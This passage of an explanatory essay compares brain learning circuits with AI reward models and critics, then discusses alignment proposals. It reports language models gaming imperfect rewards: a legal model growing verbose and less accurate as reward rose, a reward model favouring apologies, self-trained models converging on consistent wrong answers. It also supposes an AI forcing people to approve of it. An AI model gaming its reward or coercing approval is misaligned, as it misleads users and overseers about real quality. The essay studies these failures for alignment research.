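| Reward model's score | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Chance before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Chance after mild optimisation | 81% | 13% | 6% |
| Chance after strong optimisation | 6% | 0% | 94% |

Training multiplies each answer's original chance by e^(score/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the critic's targets.) The table uses a λ of 0.1 for mild optimisation and 0.01 for strong. The average score rises from 0.49 to 0.56 with mild optimisation and to 0.64 with strong. True quality rises from 0.74 to 0.83 with mild optimisation, because the model stops giving the mediocre second answer, but falls to 0.43 with strong.

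Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and they then optimised language models against the smaller ones. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the language model from where it started. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

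R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a d of about 2.7 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4, even though the smaller model's score is still rising.

This can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that almost the same formula describes methods that train a language model directly on human preferences. An imperfect reward model also doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. Its ranking is still perfect, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. Errors matter when they favour answers that optimisation can find.

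This problem still occurs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested it on 320 questions it hadn't trained on. As the training reward rose, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The reward was an imperfect substitute for accuracy, and this failure can occur whether engineers write such a substitute by hand or train it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a trained reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

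New labels help, because people can give low scores to the answers that exploited the old model. But according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round of retraining brings a smaller improvement. An animal's predictors get new labels all the time. If a false prediction of food draws a rat to an empty port, the absence of food soon provides a corrective label. We should therefore expect the amygdala to be less vulnerable to this failure than a reward model whose training has ended, except when the animal finds something, such as saccharin, that also triggers a false response in the innate circuits.

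### Predictions that confirm themselves

Byrnes's hybrid can keep a false prediction until an override corrects it. Suppose someone has a fear prediction of 1 in a harmless, unchanging situation. In defer-to-predictor mode the target is also 1, so nothing corrects the mistake. A critic with a discount factor of 0.9 would have a target of 0.9, and with a learning rate of 0.5 its prediction would fall by 5% at each step. A critic without discounting would share the hybrid's problem until the situation ended. A supervised learner would correct itself as soon as it received a label of 0.

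Pain is a partial example. In *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*, Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) taught volunteers to associate some cues with high temperatures and others with low ones, using only symbols for the temperatures. The cues then came before painful heat that didn't depend on them. Volunteers reported more pain when they expected more, and their brains' responses to the heat shifted in the same direction. The pain they felt on one trial then influenced what they expected on the next.

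This loop alone would only slow learning. Suppose felt pain lies halfway between the pain the heat would normally cause and the pain the person expects. Each error is then half its normal size, but repeated experience still brings the expectation to the correct level.

Jepma and colleagues also found a bias in learning that could make the false belief last. After a high-pain cue, volunteers learned more from pain that was worse than expected, and after a low-pain cue, they learned more from pain that was milder than expected. Suppose the same heat follows both cues and causes pain of 4 or 6 at random. If a person learns at a rate of 0.3 from errors in the direction the cue suggests and 0.1 from other errors, their expectation settles around 5.5 for the high-pain cue and 4.5 for the low-pain cue.

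The volunteers' results fit the idea that a prediction can alter its own label, but Byrnes's circuit doesn't include the learning bias. People might also be combining past experience with an uncertain sensation, which is often sensible. The results seem to conflict with Ozawa and colleagues' work on rats, in which expecting a shock weakened the pain signal. Both findings could hold if the signal that trains the amygdala is separate from the pain people report.

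Outside the laboratory, the loop could delay recovery. Jepma gives the example of a patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery and who, if it doesn't, may dismiss this as a coincidence (University of Amsterdam, *expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain*, 2018).

Language models can fall into a similar loop when they supply their own labels. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues had a model answer each mathematics question several times and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. This improved its accuracy at first. With longer training, the model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right, which kept the reward high while its accuracy collapsed.

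### Why staying on the ladder might help

A person can also keep a predictor from being corrected by avoiding the experience that would correct it. Someone who is afraid of ladders and never climbs one doesn't find out that climbing is safe, so the fear persists under any learning rule. A bank's credit model has the same problem, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans.

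Byrnes's example comes from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a teenager but wanted to join the stage crew for a school play. A teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly stopped, and afterwards he loved working on ladders. Byrnes suggests that Burns's brainstem eventually cut off the fear response because nothing was happening and the response was draining. This override gave the fear predictor the label it had been missing.

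The sudden end to the fear fits this explanation. If every safe second had supplied a label of 0, the fear should have faded gradually. But this is one person's memory of his own cure, and fear could also stop because the body tires. A better test would track each patient's fear separately, because averaging ratings across many patients would hide sudden drops that came at different times.

Byrnes's account also leaves open what happens when a frightened person climbs down from a ladder. On the floor, the fear prediction is low, and in both his circuit and an ordinary critic, this low prediction becomes the target for the moment before. Leaving should therefore teach the person something too, unless the brain pauses learning at that point. What they learn depends on how the brain represents the situation. If it represents only "on a ladder", fear of ladders should fall, but if it represents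 "on a ladder and about to leave", the person may learn only that leaving is safe.

Studies suggest that both can happen. In 1986, Stanley Rachman and colleagues treated a small group of people with agoraphobia, a fear of places that are hard to leave. Patients who could leave when their fear became too strong improved about as much as those who had to stay until it fell. But in 2009, Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported that being able to avoid a shock could preserve fear. Volunteers learned to prevent shocks by pressing a button. Those who could still press it after the shocks had stopped continued to expect shocks when the button was no longer available.

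Exposure therapy works for many anxiety disorders, but not necessarily for the reason in Burns's story. In *Maximizing exposure therapy* (2014), Michelle Craske and colleagues argue that how much a patient's fear falls during a session doesn't reliably predict how well the patient will do later. They recommend designing sessions to contradict a specific expectation, such as "I will fall", and gradually removing anything the patient relies on for safety. This fits a predictor whose target is the feared event better than one whose target is the fear reaction. Fear also often returns after successful treatment, sometimes in a new place. None of the three designs explains this return if learning overwrites one stored number, and Grewe and colleagues' mice seemed to keep much of the old memory after extinction.

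### Signs that could identify the design

The signs below are most useful when the experimenter can rule out changes in attention, movement and memory.

| Failure | Design most at risk | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| A false value spreads backward | Critic, or a hybrid between overrides | Earlier cues change value although the outcome hasn't changed |
| Bootstrapping becomes unstable | Critic with shared weights and off-policy data | Predictions exceed any total that rewards could produce |
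| A drug adds an error that can't cancel | Any learner that receives the altered error; in a critic the growth also spreads | Drug cues keep gaining value and don't block new learning |
| The teacher is wrong | Learner trained on labels | The prediction settles at the wrong label and changes when the label does |
| Some moments have no labels | Learner trained on labels | A new cue gains nothing from coming before a learned cue |
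| Optimisation exploits the score | Reward model whose training has ended | The score rises while an independent measure of quality falls |
| A prediction confirms itself | Hybrid in defer-to-predictor mode | A false prediction holds steady until an override corrects it |
| Avoidance prevents correction | All three | Fear is still strong when escape is no longer possible |

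## What does each reading imply about human values and AI alignment?

Millidge, who compares the brain's predictors to reward models, argues that empathy comes from a false prediction, and that AI systems might come to care about people in the same way. His argument matters for AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act on human values. The critic and hybrid readings suggest looking for those values instead in a critic's estimates or in the innate circuits that train the predictors.

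### Empathy as a mistake

Millidge's argument has three premises:

1. An animal can't experience the reward of every possible situation, so it needs a learned reward model that extends to new ones.
2. A brain that represented "I eat chocolate" and "she eats chocolate" as unrelated events would need two copies of every such concept. An efficient brain uses many of the same neurons for both.
3. A reward model that treats similar situations similarly will therefore give watching someone eat chocolate some of the value of eating it.

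So even an animal with purely selfish innate rewards will respond to the pleasures and pains of others. Millidge applies the same reasoning to the amygdala's predictions of reflexes. People wince at another person's pain because their brains represent it similarly to their own.

He cites experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after watching another rat receive shocks, and refused to pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. People also empathise more with those they consider similar to themselves. These findings fit his account, but they would also fit an empathy mechanism that evolved separately.

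If Millidge is right, an AI with a learned reward model might develop some concern for people even if nobody designed it to. How much would depend on how similarly the AI represented human experiences and its own. Training on human writing should make the two representations more similar, though the AI's lack of a human body might limit this. Engineers could measure the effect by showing the system examples of human experiences and recording the reward model's response.

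In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes rejects the argument. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who loves tofu might feel hopeful about feta at first sight, but only until the first bite. Similarly, he argues, a baby who likes hugs might enjoy seeing someone else get one, but the baby doesn't feel the hug, and the missing reward soon corrects the prediction.

To see how this correction works, suppose a reward model has one input that is active when anyone eats chocolate and another that is active only when the animal itself does. After the animal learns from eating chocolate itself, which has a reward of 1, each input has a weight of 0.5. The model then predicts a reward of 0.5 when the animal watches another animal eat chocolate, which is the empathy Millidge describes.

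But the watching animal tastes nothing, so its label is 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight of the shared input falls to 0.25. The next time the animal eats chocolate, both weights rise by 0.125. The prediction for its own chocolate is then back at 1, while the prediction for the other animal's is 0.375. Each further round of watching and eating cuts the second prediction by a quarter, and after ten rounds it is about 0.03. The two situations still share an input, but they differ enough for the reward model to learn to value only the animal's own chocolate.

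### What label follows an imagined taste?

Millidge partly accepts the objection, because he thinks people do lose a lot of empathy with age and experience. He suggests that some empathy lasts because the brain passes the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and returns a real reward or punishment. If that region returned a reward of 0.3 for a friend's chocolate, the prediction would settle at 0.3 instead of 0.

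This answers Byrnes's objection but changes the original claim, because empathy now needs an extra mechanism to keep it from being unlearned. Byrnes considers Millidge's description of that mechanism vague. He does accept that thoughts about oneself and others share neurons, and thinks evolved social instincts may use this. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he proposes that noticing a feeling in someone else can briefly and involuntarily trigger a different feeling in oneself, such as pleasure at a rival's suffering.

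Whether empathy lasts therefore depends on whether the predictor keeps training and, if it does, on what label it receives when the taste or pain is only imagined.

| What follows the reaction to another person's chocolate | Effect on the reaction |
|---|---|
| Training has already ended | It stays |
| A label of 0 | It fades |
| No label | It stays |
| The learner's own next prediction, without discounting | It holds steady during the scene, then weakens if the prediction drops at the end |
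| A reward from innate circuits | It settles at the size of that reward |

Byrnes's objection assumes a label of 0, but in his own hybrid circuit the absence of chocolate doesn't automatically supply one. The correction has to come from an override or from the drop in the prediction when the person's attention moves on. It would probably come eventually, unless the brain pauses learning at that moment.

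Another person's happiness can also predict a real reward. For example, a baby may be more likely to get fed when its mother is happy, so the label wouldn't always be 0. Byrnes replies that people readily drop what they learned in childhood when their situation changes. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but started without hesitation when he was old enough. Kindness that depended on getting something in return should disappear just as easily.

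The wince at another person's injury might last longer than the desire to help. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a punch to the stomach, Byrnes says, it is worth tensing 50 times to be ready once. A predictor of such a reflex should therefore learn only weakly from false alarms. Someone who rarely sees a person get punched might keep wincing for decades. A predictor that guides major decisions should learn more from its errors, because they do more harm. Millidge's argument is therefore most convincing for involuntary reactions, but alignment needs an AI that is motivated to help.

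Engineers often stop training a chatbot's reward model before using it, so any accidental concern for people could remain in the model. But the model's other mistakes would remain too, and the chatbot could learn to exploit them. Millidge agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect. He presents the effect as a starting point that engineers could strengthen through further training, not as a solution to alignment.

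Byrnes has also asked Millidge why he calls the midbrain's dopamine nuclei reward models rather than sources of true reward. The difference matters because a true reward signal can correct a mistaken prediction, while a reward model may make the same mistake. In the TD account, these neurons instead carry the TD error.

Byrnes treats Millidge's "learnt reward model" as roughly equivalent to his own valence guess, which combines features of a reward model and a critic. Millidge's three premises don't require a pure reward model. Like a reward model, a critic could extend its predictions from the animal's own experiences to those of others, and something would have to keep it from unlearning them.

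### The critic's estimates as a target

Some alignment researchers have considered aligning a critic's estimates. They start from the premise that human preferences, including those for abstractions such as freedom, are largely a critic's predictions of future reward. When people plan, they imagine an outcome and the critic estimates how good it would be. The critic also trains their habits. If an AI worked the same way, much of its behaviour would depend on one component with a simple output. Engineers might find that component easier to inspect and edit than the rest of the system.

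In one version of this proposal, engineers would prompt the AI to think about human flourishing. They would then strengthen the connections to the critic from whatever representations were active, so that the AI valued human flourishing highly.

The evidence for the first premise is better for concrete rewards than for abstract ones. Brain scans show similar responses to money and social approval in the human striatum. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to advance information about a water reward, even when the information can't change how much water the monkeys get. The neuroscientist Read Montague, who helped connect dopamine with the TD error, argues in a popular book that humans can treat almost anything as a source of reward. But no direct recordings show how dopamine neurons respond when people think about something like freedom.

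A person who avoids heroin without ever having tried it is a problem for this proposal. Heroin would strongly excite her reward system, but it would be wrong to say she prefers it. According to this objection, her avoidance is a learned behaviour stored in the actor, so someone who copied only her reward circuits would miss part of what she values.

Defenders of the proposal reply that the critic helps her refuse, because it assigns a very low value to withdrawal, or to stealing to pay for the next dose, when she imagines them. This is a good reply to part of the objection, because a critic's present estimate can differ greatly from the reward a drug would produce. A critic that has not been trained on the effects of heroin may not assign it a high value.

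However, the critic can evaluate only the consequences that come to mind, which depend on what she knows and how she habitually thinks. If she refuses out of habit, she may not consult its estimate. The estimate would also change if she became addicted, so engineers would have to decide whether to preserve her preferences from before or after the addiction. A critic's values are therefore an incomplete alignment target without the person's knowledge and habits.

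Engineers would also need to know what they were connecting to the critic. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, which describes a related approach, notes that the active neurons might represent a person saying the words "human flourishing" instead of flourishing itself. Strengthening their connections to the critic could give the AI a strong preference for hearing people say those words.

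An AI that valued the thought of freedom might be satisfied with daydreaming about freedom. Defenders expect experience to correct this, since an animal that only imagines a meal will still be hungry afterward. Hunger supplies the label in that case, but it is less clear what would supply one for an AI that had only imagined freedom.

### The reward function slot

Byrnes concludes from his hybrid that the most important thing to get right is the innate reward function, the rules that determine what the system finds good or bad before it has learned anything. He starts from the premises that the cortex learns from scratch and that hardwired circuits ultimately train its motivations. If so, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from those circuits.

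A future AI that learned as the brain does would also need a reward function. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes says the AI's source code would have a "reward function slot", and that the wrong code there would make the AI indifferent to human welfare. Nobody yet knows what the right code would be.

He supports the second premise with the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would keep acting at random and never begin to pursue justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise parenting and sociability, and others that organise aggression. These examples make it plausible that concern for others needs some innate basis, but they don't show how much of a person's values that basis determines.

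Byrnes doesn't think the behaviour of today's chatbots solves the problem. Chatbots get most of their abilities by imitating human text, and he argues that this makes them more likely to follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AI would depend much more on its reward function, so he doesn't expect the same method to work.

According to *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, continued learning tends to make a system's motivations match the reward function too closely, including its errors. For instance, if human approval were part of the reward, the AI might force people to approve of it. The same learning that would remove accidental empathy could also remove other helpful motivations that the reward function doesn't support.

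Giving an AI something like human social instincts might help, but *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes several ways this could fail. The AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness might also depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between people and a far more capable AI. Finally, the AI's desires about future outcomes might eventually overwhelm its desire to behave well.

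The strongest challenge to Byrnes's conclusion is that an AI's reward function might change after its designers write it. If learned predictions can themselves become rewards, the AI's experiences could matter as much as its innate rules.

### Can a learned prediction become a reward?

Children often keep the values their parents taught them when no parent is there to praise or punish them. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a simple computer model of how this might happen. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square in random places. A simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. Each step forward reduced its reward by 0.045, so without the caregiver the agent did best by staying still.

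The researchers trained the agent with PPO and removed the caregiver after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square. PPO includes a critic, so a critic's learned values weren't enough to preserve the behaviour once the reward disappeared.

Another agent also had a network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver left, this network's output took the place of the missing reward. The agent's total reward was

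U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

Here R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the network's prediction of it. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This agent kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver stayed.

The internal reward also helped the agent learn new tasks. Agents trained with one obstacle went on to grids with five. Those that kept learning from the internal reward did better than agents whose learning had stopped, and their results weren't significantly different from those of agents that still had a caregiver.

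In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked the second player's path, and only the agent could move it. After the caregiver left, the agent kept moving the boulder if it had the internal reward and stopped if it didn't.

The network that predicted the caregiver's reward was a reward model in the usual sense. It kept its values because the caregiver's absence counted as a missing label. If every episode without the caregiver had had a label of 0, the network would have unlearned those values, as Byrnes expects a child to unlearn its pleasure at someone else's hug. The experiment shows that this arrangement can preserve helpful behaviour, but not that the brain uses it.

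The arrangement can also preserve mistakes. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the reward model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that earned more and more internal reward, but it reached the square less often. They also point out that a caregiver who rewarded the agent for moving the boulder might teach it to value moving boulders instead of helping.

Some evidence suggests that animals acquire new rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews research on conditioned reinforcement, in which an animal works for a cue that it has learned to associate with something good. In a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then paired the sugar water with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to produce the cue, although they should no longer have wanted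 the drink.

Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself and that its cached value had entered the reward function. The first conclusion is well supported, but a critic could explain the result without the second. If the cue still had a high value, its appearance would produce a positive TD error and reinforce the lever press, even if the reward function hadn't changed. Such cues also tend to lose their reinforcing effect after many presentations without an innate reward, as a critic's estimates should. Rigoli notes that an extinguished response can return in a new setting, so some of the value may survive, but researchers haven't yet tested this properly for conditioned reinforcement.

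He also proposes that people can adopt a reward by watching others pursue it. The best evidence he cites is a 2008 experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, giving the children plastic discs for correct answers didn't improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, they performed better when they could earn discs themselves.

The discs had never come with food or any other obvious reward, so Rigoli argues that the children had begun to want them for their own sake. However, the children may have wanted what the others had, which could be an innate social desire. Testing whether they would still work for discs in private, when nobody else had any, would help distinguish these explanations.

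Innate rewards have a role even if Rigoli is right. Praise can teach a child new values only if the child already cares about praise, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built this into their agent by counting the caregiver's approval as a reward. So a weaker form of Byrnes's conclusion still holds. The designers of a brain-like AI would need to choose its innate rewards carefully, but also control which of its learned predictions could become rewards and when learning stopped updating those predictions.
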